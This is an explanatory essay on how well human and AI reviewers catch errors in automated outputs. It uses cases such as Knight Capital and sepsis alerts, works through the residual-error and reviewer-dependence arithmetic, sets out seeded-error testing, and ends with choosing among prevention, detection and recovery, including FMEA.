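In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital received warnings of a serious software fault, but nobody acted on them. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the part of the function that made it stop once it had filled an order.

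At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders set off the old function. Over about 45 minutes, the server sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

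Staff had almost an hour and a half to act before trading opened, so the early failure was mainly a failure to alert them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool did not show the limit or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

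Staff needed a diagnosis to repair the system, but they could have disconnected it from the market without knowing anything about Power Peg. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to do so. A rule such as "disconnect if this account exceeds its limit" would have removed most of the delay for diagnosis, although it would also have interrupted legitimate trading. Knight also had no automatic control to stop the orders. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. The person checking would have had days to find the missing code, before each minute of delay became expensive.

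### Permission to override

A clear rule for stopping also protects the person who applies it. Without one, an employee who disconnects a trading system has to justify the lost business, especially if the alarm turns out to be false. Many reviewers face a similar problem when they disagree with software.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, where an AI system flagged an elderly patient with dangerously low blood pressure for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The nurse in charge told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that, with her weak kidneys, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard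 the argument ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, but that it sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". The story rests largely on Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. But if the account is right, Hart had the evidence, recognised the problem and was willing to act, and the correction still depended on a doctor being within earshot, which a hospital could not rely on as a control.

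Some hospitals require a doctor's approval before a nurse can override an alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override.

A good argument for such a rule is that sepsis needs early treatment, nurses can be wrong too, and the doctor provides a second opinion. But the rule adds an escalation step, and if no doctor is free, the software's answer takes effect by default. The hospital therefore needs to set a deadline for the doctor's response and decide what the nurse should do in the meantime.

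That decision is easier for a payment office, which could let any reviewer hold a payment for an hour but let only a supervisor change the amount. A payment held by mistake arrives late, but the reviewer can release it. On an emergency ward, giving or withholding treatment can do irreversible harm, so a hold is not automatically the safe choice.

### The cost of disagreeing

Reviewers with full permission to reject an output may still find it easier to accept. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration actions to officials. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The group argues that this pushes them towards acceptance.

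The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject those they think inappropriate, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Neither this account nor the earlier one shows how often officials accept a recommendation they believe is wrong.

A target for the number of cases completed can reward officials for accepting recommendations, even when there is no target for acceptance. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes two minutes and rejecting one takes eight, because the official has to write an explanation. If 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong, an official who rejects all 10 and accepts the rest needs 260 minutes, and appears less productive than one who accepts all 100 in 200 minutes.

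Written explanations for rejections still help developers find faults in the software and may discourage officials from carelessly rejecting sound recommendations. The office could keep requiring them and allow more time for each rejection when it sets workloads. It could also ask for a short reason for each acceptance, though officials might soon start pasting in the same sentence. Rewarding rejections would instead give officials an incentive to reject correct recommendations to improve their figures.

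An organisation can also make someone responsible for an output without giving them the power to change it. For example, a housing officer might have to sign automated eviction notices that only the software supplier can alter or withdraw. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control. The signature may reassure managers that someone is preventing errors, so they see less need for another control. Unless the officer can get the power to stop a notice, the organisation should not count the signature as a review.

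### Which version takes effect

Even when a reviewer corrects an output in time and with full authority, the organisation can still use the uncorrected version. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a Florida lawyer gave this explanation for filing a petition with false citations, including one to a case that did not exist. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal dismissed the petition and ordered him to explain why it should not punish him.

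The lawyer said he normally had AI software research and write a first draft, then verified every citation and revised the text. He claimed to have done this time what he normally did, and to have removed all the fake citations. But while making final edits, he said, he mistakenly worked from the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft. He gave the court the version he had meant to file and promised to check in future that he was submitting the right one.

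The court did not decide whether this was true. It held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed, and it referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. Similarly, under a recent change to Florida's court rules, anyone who signs and files a document certifies that the authorities in it exist and are accurately cited (Nicholson and Moreno, *Florida's New AI Rule*, 2026). Checking an earlier draft does not ensure that this is true of the filed version.

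The court also found a serious omission in the corrected version, which did not mention that the court had no jurisdiction over this kind of petition. That law had been settled since at least 1979. Checking the draft's citations could not have revealed the omission. The petition would have failed even if the lawyer had filed the right document.

Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, recommends tying approval to a specific version so that any later change is visible. A computer can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from the exact contents of a file. Changing even a comma will, for practical purposes, always change the hash. When the reviewer approves a document, the system records its hash. Before release, it calculates the outgoing file's hash and blocks the file if the two do not match.

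If the Florida lawyer had approved his corrected draft in such a system and then tried to file the AI's first draft, the system would have blocked the filing. But he said he made his final edits in the wrong file. Those edits would have required a new approval, which he might have given without rereading the citations. The system should therefore show the reviewer what has changed since the last approved version. Here, the fake citations would have reappeared as new text.

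The same precaution applies when software generates the final output after approval. If an official approves a letter and a language model generates it again when sending it, the claimant may receive wording the official never read. The system should store the approved text and send exactly that. Approval should also lapse if the facts behind it change, for example when a claimant reports a new income between approval and payment.

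A hash shows only that the file is the one the reviewer approved, so it cannot reveal an error the reviewer missed, and it does not correct other copies. If an official corrects the amount in a letter but not in the payment system, the claimant will still be paid the wrong amount. The official has to correct the record that controls the payment and then confirm that the new amount has reached the payment system.

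## Measuring how much risk a review removes

An office can give its reviewers the evidence, time and authority they need and still not know how many errors they stop. To find out, it has to count both the errors reviewers remove and the errors they add.

### The residual error rate

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, and *h* the chance that a needless change to a correct output introduces an error. If the reviewer properly corrects every error they detect, the residual error rate is

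*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*fh*

Here *e*(1 − *d*) is the share of outputs with errors that the reviewer missed, and (1 − *e*)*fh* is the share with errors that the reviewer introduced.

Suppose software drafts 10,000 letters and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer detects 30% of the wrong letters but also changes 5% of the correct ones, and 10% of those changes do harm. The table compares this reviewer with one who detects 90% of the wrong letters.

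| | Detects 30% | Detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters before review | 200 | 200 |
| Errors removed | 60 | 180 |
| Errors added | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong letters at release | 189 | 69 |
| Residual error rate | 1.89% | 0.69% |

The weaker reviewer reads 10,000 letters and reduces the number of wrong ones by 11. This small reduction assumes that the reviewer corrects every detected error properly. If one correction in five is itself wrong, the reviewer removes 48 errors and adds 49.

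The benefit also depends on how often the software makes errors. If only 1% of the letters were wrong, the weaker reviewer would remove 30 errors and add about 50. At these rates, the review does more harm than good when fewer than about 1.6% of the letters are wrong, unless the errors it removes are more serious than the ones it adds.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would make them reject more wrong outputs, but also more correct ones. Signal detection theory measures separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say "yes". *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

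In this theory, every output looks suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer rejects any output that looks more suspicious than a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average wrong output and the average correct one, measured in standard deviations. The formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) use only the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

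sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

threshold = −½[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and a positive threshold means they are reluctant to reject outputs. The formulas assume that the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct outputs, which may be only roughly true.

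The letter reviewer who detects 30% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate has a sensitivity of 1.12 and a threshold of 1.08. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, which gives a sensitivity of 1.13 and a threshold of 0.72. They were no better than the letter reviewer at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and caught more errors because they objected more readily. A reviewer with the experts' rates would remove 88 errors from the 10,000 letters and add 98, so an office that chose between the two reviewers by detection rate alone would choose the one who makes the letters worse.

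If the reviewer who catches 30% of the errors became suspicious enough to catch 90%, with the same sensitivity, they would also reject 56% of the correct letters, leading to about 5,500 needless changes and 550 new errors. Catching 90% with only 5% false alarms requires a sensitivity of 2.9, which reviewers can reach only with better evidence or more skill.

A test of human review has to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers whether a long account of an AI system's steps might make errors harder for an overseer to recognise, which lowers sensitivity, or might make the overseer doubt everything, which lowers the threshold for flagging an output. If a test contained only wrong outputs, general doubt would look like better detection.

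### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the office adds a second reviewer who also misses 70% of errors. If the two miss errors independently, 49% of errors (70% × 70%) get past both, which is 98 of the 200. But an error that one person overlooks is often hard for others to see too. The second reviewer may also check less carefully because a colleague has already approved the letter.

In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook of human reliability for nuclear power plants. Its equations for this problem are part of a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Yang and Park (2026) give the equations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the table, *k* is the chance that the second person fails when unaffected by the first person's work.

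| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first missed | Errors that pass, of 200, if each misses 70% alone | Errors that pass, of 200, if each misses 10% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 98 | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 100 | 3 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 104 | 5 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 119 | 11 |
| Complete | 1 | 140 | 20 |

High dependence between two reviewers' misses raises the number of errors that pass by about a fifth when both reviewers are weak and more than fivefold when both are good. Multiplying their miss rates assumes the misses are independent, so it causes the most overconfidence about the best reviewers.

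These figures cover only the original 200 errors. If the second reviewer also changes 5% of correct letters, they add about 49 new errors. Under high dependence, they catch 21 of the original errors and perhaps 15 that the first reviewer introduced, so the second review increases the number of wrong letters. The office could avoid this by having the second reviewer raise queries instead of making changes.

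Yang and Park complain that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated dependence from students who operated a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, where 50% is high dependence and 100% is complete dependence. Each estimate relied on only one or two people who failed at both actions.

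An organisation can estimate the dependence between its own reviewers in the same way. Suppose the first reviewer misses 70 of 100 known errors, and the second misses 60 of those 70. If the second reviewer's usual miss rate is 70%, they would miss 49 of the 70 under independence and all 70 under complete dependence. The dependence is therefore (60 − 49)/(70 − 49), or 52%, which is close to the handbook's high level. The second reviewer's miss rate has to be measured on cases they judged alone.

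Dependence also varies with the kind of error. A colleague who adds up the same payslips will probably find an arithmetic error, but neither person will notice that a payslip is missing from the file.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors the first had left. It took more than 1,100 double-checks to prevent one error, and the researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically.

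More recent evidence is no clearer. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* says another review, by Koyama and colleagues, showed that double-checking is not effective. "Insufficient evidence" is the safer reading, because many studies did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently.

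Nurses who double-check medication often don't check independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the nurses confirm the details together, and warns that a record of a double-check does not show which kind took place. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that second checks were largely performative. The nurse giving the drug led the other through the items to confirm, and the second nurse had too little time to do more.

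In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. The most common item was the dose, which 48% of them checked. This is good evidence that staff often don't carry out independent checks even when a rule requires them, but only weak evidence that the checks are ineffective when staff do carry them out.

### A second AI model as the checker

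A second AI model can check every output without getting tired, and it costs much less than a second nurse. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas they would have matched a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when different companies had made the models.

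Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers also calculated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as a panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

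*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

A panel of ten weaker judges with a correlation of 0.21 is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Buying the checker from another company, or choosing a different type of system, does not guarantee independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

Having a model check its own work can be worse still. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, and every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors. Asking a model to answer again without seeing its earlier answer did not solve the problem, because the new answer repeated or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time.

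Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. They had the model identify one visible feature that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but overturned 12% of the correct ones. That may be worthwhile when many answers are wrong. But if only 2% of 10,000 accepted answers were wrong, a check with the same rates would catch 48 errors and overturn nearly 1,200 correct answers.

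Using a different model as a reviewer can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer, not a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model alone.

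A checker's instructions also affect how many errors it catches. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 short financial briefs against company filings. Twelve of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model that 30% of the briefs were wrong, which was true, it caught all 12 errors. When he told it 3%, it missed nine, and when he added that it should treat the 3% as unverified, it still missed seven. The model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors because its instructions had led it to stop looking.

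The most useful way to test a second checker, human or AI, is to give it real errors that the existing review missed. The share it finds already reflects any dependence between the two reviews, so nobody has to guess which of the handbook's equations applies.

### Testing with seeded errors

The detection rate is hard to measure from ordinary work because errors that everyone missed are not recorded. Planting known errors in the work solves this problem. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. Drug manufacturers test the people who inspect vials with sets that mix good vials with ones that have known defects, such as cracks or particles.

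An office that reviews letters could start by collecting real errors its software has made, including omissions and mistakes that only the claimant's file reveals. Someone outside the review team puts these errors into new drafts. The drafts join the normal queue, and reviewers handle them at their usual pace without knowing which drafts contain planted errors. The system must hold back all of these letters after the review so that a missed error cannot reach a claimant.

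The office then records whether the reviewer identified the planted error and whether the correction was right. Changing a different sentence does not count as identifying the error. The office also includes letters it knows to be correct, to measure false alarms and the harm they cause. If the system records which documents the reviewer opened, the office can distinguish reviewers who did not check the documents from those who did but failed to recognise the error.

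Results should be reported separately for each kind of error, because a test made up of easy errors will produce a high detection rate even if the reviewers would miss hard ones. In the opioid simulation, participants found or avoided a median of six of eight problems, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy, 60% a wristband that did not match the patient's record and 63% an expired drug. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, and those figures appeared twice in the brief. It caught only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error.

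Lijo warns that seeded errors can overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch. Invented errors may be cruder than real ones, and reviewers who know about the test may try harder. Reviewers also find errors more easily when they are common, so the office should not plant many at once. If it seeds one letter in 200 and a reviewer handles 100 a day, that reviewer will see 29 seeded errors in 58 working days.

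### How many seeded errors are enough

A reviewer whose true detection rate is 90% would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding 29 errors out of 29, and a worse reviewer would have a lower chance. So if the reviewer finds all 29, the office can conclude with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 90%. The same reasoning gives the other numbers below.

| Detection rate to establish | Seeded errors needed if the reviewer finds all | Seeded errors needed if the reviewer misses one |
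|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Even a reviewer who detects 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, so the office should plan a longer test that allows some misses, and fix the number of errors in advance. If it kept adding errors until the reviewer passed, the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

The conclusion also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. Finding 29 misprinted doses is no evidence that the reviewer would catch missing allergies. If the office spreads 30 errors evenly over five kinds, there are six of each, and finding all six of one kind supports a detection rate of only about 61% for that kind.

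The same arithmetic can show that a review is unnecessary. In Lijo's experiment, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error took up ten hours, so checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong. Finding no errors in about 67 briefs would establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate was lower. Another model wrote 140 briefs without an error, which suggests an error rate below 2.1%, although many of the briefs used the same filings and were not fully independent. Given those times, the office could skip the review once someone had checked enough briefs to establish that the error rate was below 4.5%.

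### Blind re-review and errors found later

Seeded errors measure the detection rate but not how many real errors remain. To estimate that, the office can give a random sample of released letters a blind second reading against the file. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all released letters are wrong.

If the office also has the software's original drafts judged in the same way, it can count the errors that the reviewer removed, missed and added. But 300 drafts with a 2% error rate contain only about six errors. That is too few to give a useful estimate of the reviewer's detection rate, so the office needs seeded errors as well.

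The person who re-reviews the letters will miss some errors too. Lijo notes that an audit that misses the same share of errors on both sides of a comparison makes the difference look smaller, but cannot create one. For example, if re-review misses a quarter of errors, a real fall from 200 errors to 100 will look like a fall from 150 to 75. The office will correctly conclude that the review halved the errors, but will underestimate how many are left. If the re-reviewer relies on the same incomplete file as everyone else, the audit will miss some kinds of error entirely.

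An office can also learn from errors discovered after release through complaints, appeals or returned products. It can trace each error back through the review to find which step failed, information that a detection rate does not provide.

Tracing cannot show how common errors are. Twelve confirmed errors among 10,000 letters mean that at least 0.12% were wrong, but the true figure could be many times higher. Still, these errors are the best material for the next seeded test because they have already got past a reviewer.

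### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers who check the same batch separately can provide a rough estimate of how many errors it contains. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24/0.6, or 40. Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain.

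Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first one found it. Usually, though, both find the obvious errors. The second reviewer's 60% rate therefore comes from errors that are easier than average to find. Their rate for the rest is lower, so the real total is above 40.

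In an extreme case, the batch contains another 20 errors that a reviewer could find only by phoning the claimant. If neither reviewer phones anyone, their counts and overlap stay the same and the estimate is still 40, although the true total is 60. The office should therefore treat 40 as a minimum and find out what kinds of error neither reviewer could have seen. But the estimate can be too high if the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, because they will then find few of the same errors.

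### What review records can show

Most organisations already have records of approvals, overrides and review times, which cost much less to collect than test results. None of these records is enough on its own to show that a review works.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is a poor measure of how many errors a review catches. The reviewer who detects 30% of errors changes 60 wrong letters and 490 correct ones, an override rate of 5.5%. Someone who changed 5.5% of the letters at random would have the same rate but would catch only about 11 of the 200 errors. A perfect reviewer would change only the 200 wrong letters, a rate of 2%, so a manager who took frequent overrides as a sign of careful work would rank this reviewer below the other two.

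Loring and Baptista (2026), in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, note that an approval log may not show what information the reviewer had or whether they evaluated the output independently. Review times have a similar weakness, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a letter without opening the file, or study the file without understanding it.

These records can show that a review was bad more reliably than they can show that it was good. If a reviewer approved a letter in five seconds and checking it requires reading a ten-page file, the reviewer did not check it. If nobody overrode anything in a month when re-review found 2% of the drafts wrong, the reviewers caught no errors. A sudden change in the records is also a good reason to run a test.

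### How auditors test a manager's review

Auditors of US listed companies have long had to decide whether a review works. Many companies rely on a manager to look over financial figures and investigate anything unusual. Auditors call this a management review control. In a 2013 alert, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates these auditors, warned that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that such a review works.

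Auditors consider whether the review is precise enough to catch a misstatement that would matter to investors. They look at what the manager compares, how far the company has combined the figures, and how big a difference has to be before the manager investigates. Suppose a misstatement of $1 million would matter, and the manager investigates any region whose costs differ from the budget by more than $500,000. Errors of $400,000 in each of three regions would add up to $1.2 million, but the manager wouldn't investigate any of them. The review is too imprecise even if the manager performs it perfectly.

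If the design is good enough, auditors test whether the manager follows it. They select several past reviews and check that the reports the manager used contained complete and accurate data, because a manager cannot find an error by comparing two wrong figures. They also identify differences the manager should have questioned and examine what the manager asked, what evidence came back and how the company resolved the matter. Loring and Baptista add that evidence from one transaction shows only that the control worked once, so a test has to cover the relevant period, including unusual cases.

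Precision is a useful concept for reviews of automated outputs. A supervisor who compares this month's total benefit payments with last month's may notice a fault that doubles every payment, but not one claimant's missing allowance. The office can see this limit from the review's design, before it spends anything on tests with seeded errors.

Unlike a test with seeded errors, an auditor's test may not measure how often a manager would catch a real misstatement. If no significant misstatement arose in the months the auditor selected, the records can show only that the manager followed up differences sensibly.

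### When to test again

A detection rate describes how well particular people catch a particular system's errors under particular conditions. Loring and Baptista recommend deciding in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation, such as a material change in the model, its data, its purpose or how much it can do without approval.

A new model can make different errors, so the old seeded errors may no longer be representative. The office should check a sample of the new model's outputs against the source files, then build a new test from the errors it finds. It should do this even if the new model is clearly better. When the share of wrong letters fell from 2% to 1% in the earlier example, the same review went from slightly useful to slightly harmful. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rarer.

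A larger workload does not change the software's errors, but it gives reviewers less time to find them. The office can retest reviewers at the new pace by planting the same kinds of error in new letters. It could also test reviewers from the start at the highest workload it expects. If they pass at 100 letters a day, the result supports using them at 80 but not at 150. New reviewers, a redesigned screen, or a new type of claimant can also change the detection rate.

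Some changes happen without the office deciding on them, such as a supplier updating its model overnight or claims gradually becoming more complicated. The office should require suppliers to announce updates and record the model version with each output. A few seeded errors every month, along with a small random re-review, can reveal unannounced changes. With so few cases, one bad month may be chance, so the office should run a full test before concluding that the review has become worse.

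## Choosing between prevention, detection and recovery

When a test shows that reviewers miss most errors of one kind because they lack the evidence to detect them, the organisation needs a different control to either prevent those errors or repair the harm.

Take a clinic whose software drafts replies to patients' messages. A doctor reads each draft, edits it and sends it. The clinic has thought of six ways in which a reply could go wrong:

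- Impossible dose: the draft tells a patient to take 4,000 milligrams of ibuprofen instead of 400.
- Contradiction of the record: the draft recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy.
- Omitted warning: the draft explains how to take a blood thinner but leaves out the signs of bleeding that need urgent care.
- Outdated guidance: the official advice on a vaccine changes, but every draft still gives the old advice.
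- Wrong recipient: a reply containing one patient's test results goes to another patient.
- Harm apparent weeks later: the draft tells a patient that a cough needs no appointment, and the cough turns out to be a symptom of lung cancer.

The same doctor reads all of these drafts, but has a much better chance of stopping some of the errors than others.

### The decision rule

The clinic should choose controls for each kind of error separately, based on when and how someone could find the error and whether the harm could still be reversed by then.

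| When and how someone can find the error | Main control |
|---|---|
| Before release, by reading the output and the evidence | Human review |
| Before release, but only by calculating or by comparing many records | Automated check |
| Only after release, while the harm is still reversible | Recovery |
| Only after the harm has become irreversible | Prevention, or not automating the step |

This rule exists because each control depends on something different. Review needs evidence that a person can examine before release. An automated check also needs evidence, but it can use calculations and comparisons that would take a person too long. Recovery can use evidence that appears later, provided someone finds it in time to undo the harm. Prevention requires someone to foresee a kind of error and have a way to rule it out, but nobody has to find a particular error.

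Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, similarly distinguish between preventing failures and correcting them later. They argue that correction works only if someone can detect the error and then reverse it or sufficiently reduce its consequences. For example, a bank may miss a fraudulent payment at first but still catch it in time to take the money back. A car's fuel-injection system, by contrast, works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers have to build the limits into it.

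Prevention is not always the best choice, even when it is possible. The clinic could prevent every wrong dose by never letting the software mention doses, but doctors would then have to write every reply about doses themselves.

Fixing an error after release can also be cheaper than looking for it beforehand, as when a receptionist redirects the few patients whose appointment letters name the wrong room. The organisation can therefore use the rule to identify which controls can work, but it still has to compare their costs.

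People make mistakes too, so leaving a step to a person does not make it safe. Using a person makes most sense when they can do something the software cannot. For example, a doctor who handles the message about the cough can ask how long it has lasted, listen to the patient's chest or order a scan.

Severity determines how many layers of control the clinic needs. Suppose the software puts a dangerous dose in 100 of the 100,000 replies it drafts each year, and an automatic limit blocks 90 of them. If doctors catch a third of the remaining ten, as they did with the faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment, about seven dangerous replies still reach patients. Seven wrong room numbers a year would be tolerable, but for dangerous doses the clinic needs another layer, such as a pharmacist who checks the dose before handing over the drug.

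Even seven may be an optimistic estimate, because doctors may catch fewer than a third of the doses that the automatic limit lets through. The limit removes the most extreme doses, which are the easiest for a doctor to notice.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which failures to tackle first. They break a process into steps, list the ways in which each step can fail, and work out the causes and effects of each failure. In a common version, they then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

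- Severity: how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence: how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detection: how hard it would be to find the failure in time. A high score means that it is hard to detect, so a failure that existing controls would almost never find scores 10.

They multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and start with the failures that have the highest numbers.

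Drug manufacturers use this method too. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common standards for medicines. It lists FMEA among its recommended tools, along with an extended version that gives each failure a relative score based on severity, probability and detectability. The guideline does not prescribe a scale.

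It defines detectability as "the ability to discover or determine the existence, presence, or fact of a hazard", where a hazard is a potential source of harm. The more detectable a failure is, the lower its detection score.

The definition also doesn't say when someone must be able to discover the hazard, which matters a great deal when choosing controls. Lung cancer is detectable on a scan, but that does not help a doctor who has only a message about a cough. The clinic should therefore score detection at release and separately record when each failure would later become visible.

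Under the guideline, risk has only two components, the probability of harm and its severity. Detection matters because finding an error can make harm less likely. Prevention lowers the occurrence score, a working check lowers the detection score, and recovery can lower the severity of the harm. According to the European Medicines Agency text, a measure against one risk can introduce another or worsen an existing one, so the clinic should score the failures again after each change.

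### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Two quite different failures in the clinic's drafts can have the same product:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Old opening hours | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The scores are ranks. A failure with an occurrence score of 6 happens more often than one with a score of 2, but not necessarily three times as often. Likewise, a severity of 9 might be thousands of times worse than a severity of 3. Multiplying the scores wrongly treats them as measured quantities.

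Suppose an occurrence score of 2 means one reply in 100,000 and a score of 6 means one in 500. A million replies would then contain ten dangerous doses and 2,000 wrong opening hours. If a detection score of 5 means that reviewers catch half of them, five patients would receive a dangerous dose and 1,000 would receive the wrong opening hours. The clinic should deal with the doses first, although both failures score 90.

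The product also makes it easy to take credit for a weak review. If the clinic has no check on doses, it might score detection at 10, for a product of 180. It could then halve the product by writing "a doctor reviews the reply" and changing the score to 5, without showing that doctors catch any of the errors. A test with seeded errors would provide evidence for the new score.

Car manufacturers have moved away from multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores. In 2019 their American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a table of "action priorities". The table assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Under this table, the dangerous dose is a medium priority and the old opening hours are a low one.

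Action priorities indicate how urgently a team should act, but the clinic has to look at the separate scores to choose a control. If detection scores 9 because the evidence does not exist yet, the clinic should work on preventing the error or repairing the harm instead of paying for another reviewer.

### Preventing errors

Restricting the software's scope means giving it only tasks where its errors are tolerable or other controls can deal with them. The clinic might allow drafts about appointments and repeat prescriptions but send every message about a new symptom straight to a doctor. This prevents the software from dismissing the cough.

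However, someone or something has to sort the messages. If a patient asks for a repeat prescription and mentions chest pain in the last line, a program that sorts messages by subject would send the message to the software. The restriction also means the clinic saves less time than it hoped.

A restriction can stop working when people use the system differently. In one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, a self-driving car relies on a passenger who can take over in bad weather, but its owner later uses it to transport children. The clinic would have a similar problem if it set dose limits for adults and parents started writing in about their children.

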